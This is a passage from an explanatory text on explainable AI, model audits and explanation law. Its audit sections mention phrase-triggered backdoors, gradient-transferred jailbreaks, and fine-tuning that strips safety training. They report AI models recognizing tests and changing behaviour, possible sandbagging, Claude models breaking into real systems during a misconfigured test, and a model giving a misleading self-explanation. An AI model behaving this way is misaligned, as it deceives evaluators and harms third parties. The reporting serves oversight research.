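None of these contains a mistake. The numbers differ because each method measures something different, but a manager who saw only one line of the table wouldn't know that.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists expected the methods to agree on which inputs mattered most, in what order, and in which direction, though not on the exact numbers. One recalled a loan refusal where one method showed a bankruptcy counting against the applicant and another showed it counting in the applicant's favour.

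The researchers measured agreement partly by the share of top inputs that two explanations have in common. If two lists of five share three inputs, the agreement is 0.6. The researchers compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found frequent disagreement for every type of model they tested.

They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know what to do. The example suggests that it is better to decide on the question first and then pick the method that answers it, though this only helps if the method does so reliably.

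### What an attribution can't reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and integrated gradients can be no better than guessing for some of the questions people most often ask, such as whether raising an input slightly would raise or lower the output. A borrower needs to know this to improve a credit application.

For example, suppose a model estimates a caller's wait from queue length alone. It gives 60 seconds for the baseline queue of 2 and 180 seconds for a queue of 8. Queue length is the only input, so the attribution assigns it all of the extra 120 seconds. The estimate might rise steadily with queue length, reaching 200 seconds for a queue of 9. Or it might rise to 220 seconds for a queue of 6 and then fall to 160 for a queue of 9, because the centre calls in extra staff. The attribution for the queue of 8 is the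 same in both cases, but one more caller raises the estimate in the first and lowers it in the second.

The theorem covers every method with two properties. The attributions must add up to the difference from the baseline, and if a model simply adds separate effects, each input's attribution must depend only on its own effect. The type of model must also be flexible enough to change direction away from the case in question, as most neural networks are. Suppose that someone uses only the attribution to judge whether the output rises or falls. Let p be their lowest chance of being right over all models in which it rises, and q the same for all models in which it falls. Then

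p + q ≤ 1

A coin toss has p = q = 0.5, so it does equally well.

This result concerns the worst case, and real models might behave better, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a simple family of curves. They found that the sign of the attribution was wrong for between 25% and 50% of them. In experiments, they trained ten neural networks on each of several real datasets, moved one input at a time up and down by a tenth of its range, and checked whether the attributions predicted the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing. LIME and plain gradients could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method did about as well as guessing.

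Their remedy is to run the model many times. To see how one more caller would change the estimate, an engineer can raise the queue from 8 to 9 and run the model again. This doesn't require an attribution, but the engineer does need to know which question to ask.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) criticizes the use of Shapley values for a different task, ranking inputs by importance. It defines an input as irrelevant if it appears in none of the smallest sets of facts that guarantee the output. The paper proves that for some functions with yes–no inputs, an irrelevant input can get a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. Even if Shapley values were never meant to identify such sets, people read them as rankings of what mattered, so someone who investigates the top input first could waste time on one that wasn't needed for the decision.

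### Do explanations help people decide?

An explanation with mathematical faults could still help a doctor or a fraud analyst make better decisions. Haag's (2026) *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, a meta-analysis of 27 articles, is the largest summary of the evidence on whether explainable AI (XAI) helps in this way. People who received predictions with explanations performed better than people who had no help, but only slightly better than people who received the predictions alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true effect may be smaller still. No type of explanation was clearly better than the others.

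Adding explanations to a model's predictions improved doctors' average accuracy in one study but made no clear difference in another. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations as well. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding gradient maps as explanations raised it to 88.5%, a further gain too small to distinguish from chance.

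Explanations often raise confidence without raising accuracy. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values with no explanation, using 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, some of them professional fraud analysts. None of the versions reliably improved accuracy, but three multiplied the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 1.5. The others had smaller effects on confidence, some close to zero. The usual technical measures of explanation quality didn't predict which versions the analysts would find clear. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people got 37.0% of a difficult task right on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, though their confidence rose at that last step.

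A useful explanation would make people follow correct advice more often and wrong advice less often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, which was not a significant difference. Overall, they relied on the advice appropriately 2 to 4 percentage points more often, mainly because they had become more willing to follow it, which helps when most of the advice is correct. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people also relied on predictions more when a language model explained them, but much of the increase was on wrong predictions, and people's accuracy didn't change.

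One reason may be that people don't read explanations closely. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that they often ignored the details, especially when the AI agreed with them. Asking users whether they like an explanation won't reveal this problem. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) cites research in which people were as satisfied with empty explanations as with ones they could act on.

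*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* describes exceptions among people without medical training who interpreted radiology reports. In some cases, the person and the AI were both wrong at first, but the person found the right answer after seeing the AI's explanation, apparently because it made them reconsider their own answer.

### Language models' explanations of themselves

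A language model can produce an explanation of its own answer in fluent English, without LIME or SHAP. Fluency makes the explanation plausible but is no evidence that it is faithful, because the model generates it the way it generates any other text.

Researchers can test such an explanation by checking whether it helps someone predict the model's other answers. Suppose a language model estimates 300 seconds for the Monday call and explains that the queue is long. A reader would expect about the same estimate for a queue of 8 on an ordinary day. If the model answers 180, the explanation has left out something important.

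Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied this idea to 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models answered yes–no questions about, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, and explained their answers. Five other language models then predicted the first model's answer to a similar question, in which at most two facts were different. They did this once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

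(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, for instance, it removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error. Its score is therefore 30%. A perfect explanation would score 100%.

The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations contained information about how they decide, but most of the prediction errors remained. A model's own explanations were also more useful than those a different model wrote for the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. The researchers infer that models have some access to information about themselves that an outsider lacks.

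Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one test, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and gave the principle of not taking active measures as its reason. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

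Most of the misleading explanations don't suggest a hidden bias, as this example does. In questions about people's incomes, explanations were about 1.4 times as likely to mislead when the two cases differed in education, while a difference in sex or race had almost no effect. The researchers think the models mainly have trouble describing how they use the most relevant facts.

The score measures whether an explanation helps to predict answers, but an explanation could mention the right facts and still be wrong about how the model combined them. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses a different test, in which researchers edit the explanation to support another answer, give it back to the model, and check whether the model's answer changes. But a model that follows any explanation it is given would pass this test even if its original explanation did not describe how it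 reached its answer.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests don't suit language models' explanations of themselves, partly because a model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question twice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that different tests can lead to different conclusions about faithfulness because each relies on its own assumptions.

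### Debugging and appeals

The best defence of post-hoc explanations is that even an imperfect one can suggest what to investigate. Ribeiro and his co-authors deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 of the students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The researchers had made the fault easy to recognize, so the result doesn't show that LIME would reveal a subtler one.

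Their test with text was closer to real work. Two classifiers sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. One scored 94.0% on the standard test but only 57.3% on new web pages, because it had relied on accidental clues such as the word "Posting" in the headers. The other scored 88.6% on the standard test and 69.0% on the new pages. People who weren't machine-learning experts generally picked the better classifier after reading a few explanations. Others marked words that the worse classifier should ignore, and it was retrained without them. After three rounds, which took about 11 minutes in total, the retrained versions were much more accurate on the new pages.

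This helps explain why results are better for debugging than for decisions. An engineer who suspects a word can remove it, retrain the model and measure the result, so a wrong explanation wastes only some time. A fraud analyst usually has to decide on the case immediately, with no similar way to test the explanation.

Someone who appeals against a decision also needs only a lead. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan because of an income of £30,000, and the applicant earns £50,000, the applicant can send in a payslip. Neither of them has to understand the model. Wachter and colleagues list grounds for contesting a decision as one of three purposes of an explanation, along with understanding it and knowing what to change next time. (Whether a counterfactual satisfies a legal duty to give reasons is a separate question.)

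But a true counterfactual can leave out the fact an applicant would most want to challenge. Suppose the bank's model would have approved the loan with either an income of £45,000 or a different postcode. If the bank mentions only the income, the applicant won't learn that the postcode mattered. A model's owner who wants to mislead people can choose or design explanations that hide what the model relies on. If the bank published a readable model of the kind Rudin prefers, an outsider could find the postcode in the formula. With a black box, someone would have to run the model on many pairs of applications that differed only in postcode, which a single applicant can't do.

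## Auditing a model that no one can read

An auditor can run a bank's model on thousands of pairs of loan applications that differ only in postcode. If the model consistently rejects applications from one postcode and approves otherwise identical ones from another, the auditor has found a harmful pattern without learning how the network produces it.

An audit checks a system against a stated standard, which must be specific enough to test. "Wait estimates should be fair" is too vague, but a call centre could promise that the average error in its wait estimates for Spanish-speaking callers will stay within 3 seconds of the average error for English-speaking callers. The centre must not hand-pick the evidence to make itself look good, and the auditor must be independent enough to publish a bad result. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024)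 cites earlier research that found audits of algorithms limited in scope, independence, access, professionalism and disclosure of methods and results.

A caller who wants to know why one estimate was 300 seconds needs an explanation, but the audit does not require one. A call centre could pass it with a network that nobody can explain, and using a one-line formula that everybody can read would not guarantee a pass.

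### An outcome audit of wait estimates

Suppose that callers choose English or Spanish from a menu and a neural network then estimates their wait. For each call, the auditor records

error = estimate − actual wait

and compares the average error in the two languages. Errors vary from call to call, so a small sample could show a gap that is only chance. Suppose that their standard deviation is 28 seconds, about the size of the network's typical error for one common type of call in Rotterdam. The number of calls needed in each language is

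n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² / d²

where σ is the standard deviation and d is the smallest gap the auditor wants to detect. Setting z₁ to 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of size d. For a gap of 3 seconds, the auditor needs about 1,370 calls in each language.

With that many calls, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 28 × √(2/1,370), or 1.07 seconds. The auditor reports a gap if the measured difference is more than 2.1 seconds, which is 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap is 3 seconds, the measured difference will exceed 2.1 seconds about 80% of the time. Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many calls, about 5,470 per language. If only 2% of callers choose Spanish, the centre has to handle 68,500 calls to collect 1,370 in Spanish.

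Suppose the measured gap is 0.4 seconds. The margin of error is 2.1 seconds either way, so the true gap is probably below 2.5 seconds and the centre has probably kept its promise. If the measured gap is 3.4 seconds, there is very probably a real gap, but it could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 5.5 seconds, so the auditor can't yet say the centre has broken its promise.

The formula assumes that the errors are independent, but estimates given during the same rush tend to be wrong in the same direction. If calls come in groups of 20, with a correlation of 0.1 between errors in the same group, the auditor needs 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many calls, or about 4,000 per language. The auditor also can't check the estimates given to callers who hang up, because there is no actual wait to compare them with. If people often hang up when the wait turns out much longer than they were told, the audit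 misses some of the worst errors.

Even a well-run audit reveals little about rare conditions. Suppose a fault affects one call in 2,000 and makes the estimate ten minutes too low. There is about a 25% chance that none of the 2,740 audited calls has the fault. If one Spanish call has it, the Spanish average moves by only 600/1,370 = 0.44 seconds, which looks like chance variation. An auditor who also lists the largest errors would notice that call, but would have only one example to investigate.

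The result also applies only to the version of the network that took the calls, so the auditor has to repeat the test after each retraining, and each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm. If the centre retrains every three months and there is no real gap, there is a 19% chance that at least one of the year's four audits will report one.

The auditor also can't tell from these averages what causes a gap. Spanish-speaking callers may phone at busier times, when estimates tend to be too low, or the network may respond to the language itself. To find out, the auditor has to run the network twice on the same call, changing only the language, which isn't possible with call records alone.

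### What each kind of access can show

Here are some claims that an auditor of this call centre might make, with invented findings:

| Access | A claim it could support |
|---|---|
| Outputs for inputs that the auditor chooses | Changing only the language from English to Spanish lowers the estimate by 4 seconds |
| Logs of real calls, or live experiments | In March, the average error differed by 3 seconds between the two languages |
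| Weights and activations | With the language removed from the inputs, a classifier can still work it out from the network's activations |
| Training data and internal records | Only 2% of the training calls were in Spanish, and the engineers knew this in January |

Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs more than a model's outputs, mainly because an auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. This limit matters more for a language model, which accepts any text, than for a wait estimator with ten inputs. A language model could have a backdoor, meaning that someone trained it to misbehave whenever its input contains a certain phrase. If the phrase is three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take almost 32 years.

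Access to the weights helps the auditor direct the search for weaknesses. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. An auditor who can see only outputs would have to change these one at a time, running the network more than 150,000 times, to measure how each affects the result. With the weights, the auditor can use backpropagation to calculate all the effects in one pass, then shift every value slightly in the direction that increases the error, and repeat. According to Casper and colleagues, this method finds weaknesses in image networks much more effectively than an unguided search.

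The advantage is less clear for language models. Words can't change by a tiny amount, and some of the most effective attacks are prompts that people wrote by hand. Several strong attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 did use gradients, but researchers took them from another model whose weights were public, found text that made that model fail, and then tried the text on the closed models. Casper and colleagues reply that gradient searches and handwritten prompts find different kinds of failure, since the searches often produce gibberish that no human tester would think to type.

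An auditor who sees only outputs can't examine the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked its answer. An auditor with more access can switch off the filter or fine-tune the model, which means giving it a short extra round of training. Some language models have lost almost all their safety training after fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples. This risk matters if customers can fine-tune the model or if someone might steal it.

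Casper and colleagues' most ambitious example concerns sycophancy, a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Testing outputs can show that a model flatters conservatives or liberals, but no number of good answers can prove that it never will. It would be stronger evidence if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user had mentioned being conservative or liberal, because a model can't adapt its answers to information its activations don't contain. But the classifier may be too weak to find the information. Researchers who study networks' internals have also learned that a model may not use information that a classifier can find.

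Auditors can find problems by examining the training data, without testing the model. Researchers who searched widely used datasets found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Outside auditors can also use records of a company's own tests to see what the company has already tried.

### The case for testing outputs

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit requires at least output testing. An auditor can use it on any type of model, repeat it as often as needed, and collect concrete evidence about the system that people will use. It also carries less risk for the owner than stronger forms of access. This does not contradict Casper and colleagues, because access to outputs can be necessary for an audit without being sufficient.

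Google went further in 2021 while lobbying the European Union over a draft of the AI Act, claiming that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google was partly right about source code, since outsiders couldn't learn the effect of X's blue badge from the code but could have learned it by running the trained network. But that doesn't justify denying auditors the weights or the training data.

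*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also argues that output tests are guaranteed to reflect accurately how the system would behave in practice. This holds for a wait estimator, which receives ten numbers and cannot tell a realistic test from a real call, but it no longer holds for the most capable language models. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the AI company Anthropic found its models sometimes recognized a test and changed their behaviour, and that the company thought this might happen more often than researchers could detect. A model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

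A more practical objection to deeper access is that auditors might leak a valuable model. Casper and colleagues suggest three safeguards from other fields:

- The auditor sends tests to the company's servers, which run them on the model and return the results without releasing the weights.
- The auditor works at the company's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency does something similar with more than 300 inspectors, who visit nuclear facilities.
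- Contracts and laws impose confidentiality and forbid conflicts of interest, as they do for financial auditors.

Keeping a model's weights from an auditor is hard, because some results would let the auditor reconstruct them. Casper and colleagues treat the design of a system that prevents this as an open research problem. They add that a company's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since competitors regularly try to hire them.

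Auditors could test chosen inputs and check call records to answer most of the questions that the call centre's callers might raise. But no finite number of outputs can show that a chatbot will *never* help someone build a weapon.

### An audit of Twitter's feed

Auditors can sometimes get their evidence from a company's users instead of the company. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 and had them install a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking algorithm had chosen for each user, while covering the screen so the user couldn't read them. At the same moment, the researchers requested the ten newest tweets from the accounts the user followed.

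Each user then saw the tweets from both feeds in random order and answered questions about each one, such as how angry its author seemed, how angry it made the user feel, and whether the user wanted to see tweets like it. Comparing two feeds for the same person let the researchers separate the algorithm's effect from the effect of the user's choice of accounts to follow. They had registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, which prevented them from picking out striking results afterward.

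These are some of the differences between the ranked feed and the chronological one, in standard deviations:

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Author's anger | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | | +0.24 |
| Author's hostility to political opponents | | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | | +0.08 |
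| Reader wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If scores followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.47 would mean that a random score from the ranked feed was higher than one from the chronological feed about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if the feeds were the same. An effect of 0.24 would mean 57%. These differences are modest but unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers tested 26 outcomes, and every result significant at the usual 5% level also passed a much stricter test that adjusts for the number of outcomes.

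One of their predictions was that the ranked feed would make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, on the theory that Twitter wants people to come back. Readers instead reported more of all four emotions.

The last row of the table is probably the most useful for setting a standard for feeds. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. But people said they wanted to see its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. The algorithm would therefore meet a standard based on time spent but fail one based on what people say they want from political content.

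The researchers also simulated a feed that ranked each user's roughly 20 tweets by how much the user wanted to see them. It contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from political opponents and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side hardly changed. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing users more tweets from their own side.

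Milli and colleagues list several limits. Their participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users, and answering questions about 20 tweets is different from scrolling past them. The experiment measured reactions to individual tweets, not lasting changes in opinion. A 2023 experiment on Facebook and Instagram found that changing the ranking algorithm did not significantly change users' political polarization over periods of up to three months. On the other hand, users may learn to write the kind of tweet the algorithm favours, which would make the chronological feed angrier too and hide part of the algorithm's effect.

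The ranked feed could also include tweets from accounts the user didn't follow, while the chronological feed included only tweets from followed accounts. The comparison therefore measures the whole system rather than the ranking network alone. It also doesn't show why the network selected angry tweets. The network may have learned that anger attracts replies, but an auditor would need other evidence to establish that.

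The figures from February 2023 may also no longer apply, because X has since replaced the ranking model with a transformer. Bekavac and Mayer's more recent audit relied on X's code, so it couldn't measure how the feed affects its readers. A repeat of the 2023 experiment could measure this without access to X's code or models, if researchers could still collect both feeds.

### Searching the logs

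Auditors can use logs to see what a system did when nobody was testing for the problem in question, but they first have to find the relevant ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that failed the first time. In some tests of hacking ability, Anthropic had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, and they broke into other organizations' real systems.

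Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have had internet access, and disclosed three incidents in July. It had relied on an AI agent to find the transcripts, and the agent had missed some. Staff found the missing ones in August while assembling records for METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that assesses AI companies' models. The missing transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

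Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

That is reassuring, but finding four known incidents is a weak test of the method. A search that caught only half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. Anthropic could learn more by planting artificial incidents of different kinds and counting how many the search found. The reviewer was also an Anthropic model, so it might share blind spots with the models it was checking.

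### What METR saw and the public didn't

Most people who read an audit can't see the evidence behind it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions, a fault known as misalignment. The argument was a chain of claims, including that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment Anthropic didn't know about was unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the potential harm. The report rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in the previous report. Anthropic published a redacted version and gave METR the full one.

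In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and gave less credit to the safeguards and the models' training. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they came to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

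Suppose the public version of a report describes ten problems, nine of which monitoring caught, and leaves out five others that monitoring missed. The success rate is 90% in the public version but 60% in the full one. A careful reader could check every step of the public version's reasoning and still be misled.

The withheld examples changed the reasons for the "low" verdict but not the verdict itself. If the risk is low because monitoring works, it may stay low when the company trains a more capable model, but if it is low because current models aren't capable enough to do serious harm, it could rise with the next one.

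METR had reached a similar judgment about an earlier report, in which Anthropic concluded in February that its models posed very little risk by automating research. In May, METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence inadequate to establish it. METR published both its original review and an updated one, with a list of the differences.

In the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the full report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any passage. Anthropic removed nothing. METR changed some wording and clarified its method but kept its conclusions. METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its assessments, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, although AI companies give it free use of their models. Refusing payment makes METR more independent than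 a paid consultant, but a company that can veto a review still has a good deal of power over it.

For a second review, which METR published in November, Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks and let it interview employees. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, this time from models that speed up AI research. But METR thought it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by mid-July.

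This time Anthropic redacted some of the evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR as saying that the redactions included some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up their own research, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

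METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on it. Readers can't check the redacted evidence, but they know that it exists and that it mattered. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an assessment of four companies, is more reassuring. It states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report mentions it. Without such notices, readers couldn't tell whether the redacted information mattered.

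In October, Anthropic also agreed to give six METR researchers the same access as its employees. Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a leading AI company. He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents and to leave some unread. Anthropic's own record supports his concern. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its automatic screening for chemical and biological weapons that its own staff, with full access, hadn't noticed earlier.

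## What the law requires to be explained

If a bank refuses someone a loan, that person may have a legal right to know why, even if the bank used a neural network that its own engineers can't explain. Most everyday predictions carry no such right. Legislators and regulators changed several of the existing rules in 2025 and 2026, and this is how they stand in December 2026:

| Rule | Who gets the explanation | What it covers | Status |
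|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | The person the decision affects | How the system used their data to reach the result | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The person the decision affects | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally applies, but probably has little effect before December 2027 |
| EU Digital Services Act | Users, auditors, regulators and approved researchers | How a platform ranks content, and the risks this creates | In force |
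| US credit law | An applicant whom a lender turns down | The main reasons for the refusal | In force, though the regulator has withdrawn its guidance on algorithms |
| US banking guidance | The bank's own reviewers and its supervisors | Whether a model is sound and fit for its purpose | New version since April 2026, not binding |

A wait estimate usually triggers none of these requirements. Being told to expect a five-minute wait doesn't change a caller's legal position or finances, and a model can predict the wait without data on the caller's identity. But the AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that prioritize emergency calls, so an ambulance service could come under the Act if it used a model to decide whom to help first.

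### The logic of an automated decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them, such as the refusal of an online loan. In many of these cases, they can also ask for a human to step in and can contest the result.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided in 2023 that the duty to explain automated decisions can cover credit agencies as well as lenders. A German lender had refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the applicant a poor score. SCHUFA outlined its method to the applicant but kept the weights secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. Under that argument, the duty to explain the formula would fall only on the lender, which had never seen it. The CJEU held that calculating a score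 is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to offer a contract, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

That ruling left open how much the agency has to explain, which the CJEU addressed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain facts about her equal weight, and the score it sent her showed *very good* credit. It claimed that trade secrets protected the rest. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained enough, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and the customer went back to court.

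The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought the company should disclose the customer's data, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. He also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's explanation. A company with a simple scorecard could supply all this easily, while one with a neural network could supply the data and the formula, but the formula might have millions of parameters, and no factor would have a fixed value.

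The CJEU instead held that the customer has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, and the complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. A bank that uses a neural network therefore has to do more than publish the network's parameters, even if nobody understands them.

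The CJEU said that the Vienna court might accept a counterfactual explanation, which a bank with a black box could give. The bank would tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. The CJEU left it to the Vienna court to decide whether this would be enough in the customer's case.

The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that sounds right but misdescribes the model. The customer will rarely be able to detect such an explanation, because the CJEU didn't adopt the expert's list or give her a general right to check the explanation against the formula. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. The CJEU held that EU law doesn't allow a rule like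 Austria's, which normally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

These rights may change. The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR that, as of July, still had to go through the EU's legislative process, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Many lenders show a score to an employee who makes the final decision. If the employee uses real judgement and doesn't rely heavily on the score, the GDPR right may not apply. The EU's AI Act fills part of this gap. Article 86 lets people ask an organisation to explain a decision it based on the output of a high-risk AI system, if the decision seriously affects them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act lists most systems that assess a person's creditworthiness as high-risk.

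The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* requires the organisation to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The organisation doesn't have to explain how the model computed its output, so a lender might argue that it has done enough by telling an applicant that a low score counted heavily against them. The right to an explanation also applies only where no other EU law already provides it.

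It is hard to say when Article 86 starts to matter. It has applied since 2 August 2026, when the Act became generally applicable. But a few days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the rules for high-risk systems, which now start on 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses on the same list. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the delay includes the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. A person can therefore already invoke the right in Article 86, but that right depends on a classification that has no legal effect yet.

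Another clause could weaken the right for longer. The Act covers systems put on the market before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Read literally, the clause exempts a bank's existing credit model from Article 86 as well as from the technical requirements, as long as the bank doesn't significantly change the design. The bank would presumably argue that retraining the same network on newer data doesn't change its design.

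### Rules for recommender systems

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to state in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters of their recommender systems and the reasons for those parameters' relative importance. This disclosure explains how the system works in general, not why a particular post appeared in a user's feed. X could comply by telling users that its transformer relies mainly on the posts they recently engaged with, although nobody could say how much a particular like mattered.

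A platform also has to give a user specific reasons if it removes or demotes their post for being illegal or breaking the platform's rules. It doesn't have to do this if a post ranks low only because the model predicts few likes.

Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that doesn't use profiling, assess the risks their systems create for society, and pay for an independent audit every year. Regulators can demand an explanation of how a recommender system works and how the company tested it, and approved researchers can request internal data to study its risks. These requirements work better for a black box than a right to individual reasons would, since auditors and researchers can learn a lot from outputs and logs. For AI systems inside these platforms, the 2026 amendment to the AI Act makes the risk assessments and audits the first step in checking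 compliance with the Act.

In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act. The violations were the misleading design of the blue badge, a poor public archive of advertisements, and obstacles to researchers who wanted public data. None of them concerned how X explains its rankings. In January 2026, the Commission extended a separate investigation of X to cover the platform's move to a recommender based on Grok.

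### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for denying credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that turns down an application must either give the applicant the specific main reasons or tell them they can request those reasons. The lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low or that they didn't meet its internal standards. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, these requirements apply whether a person or a computer made the decision.

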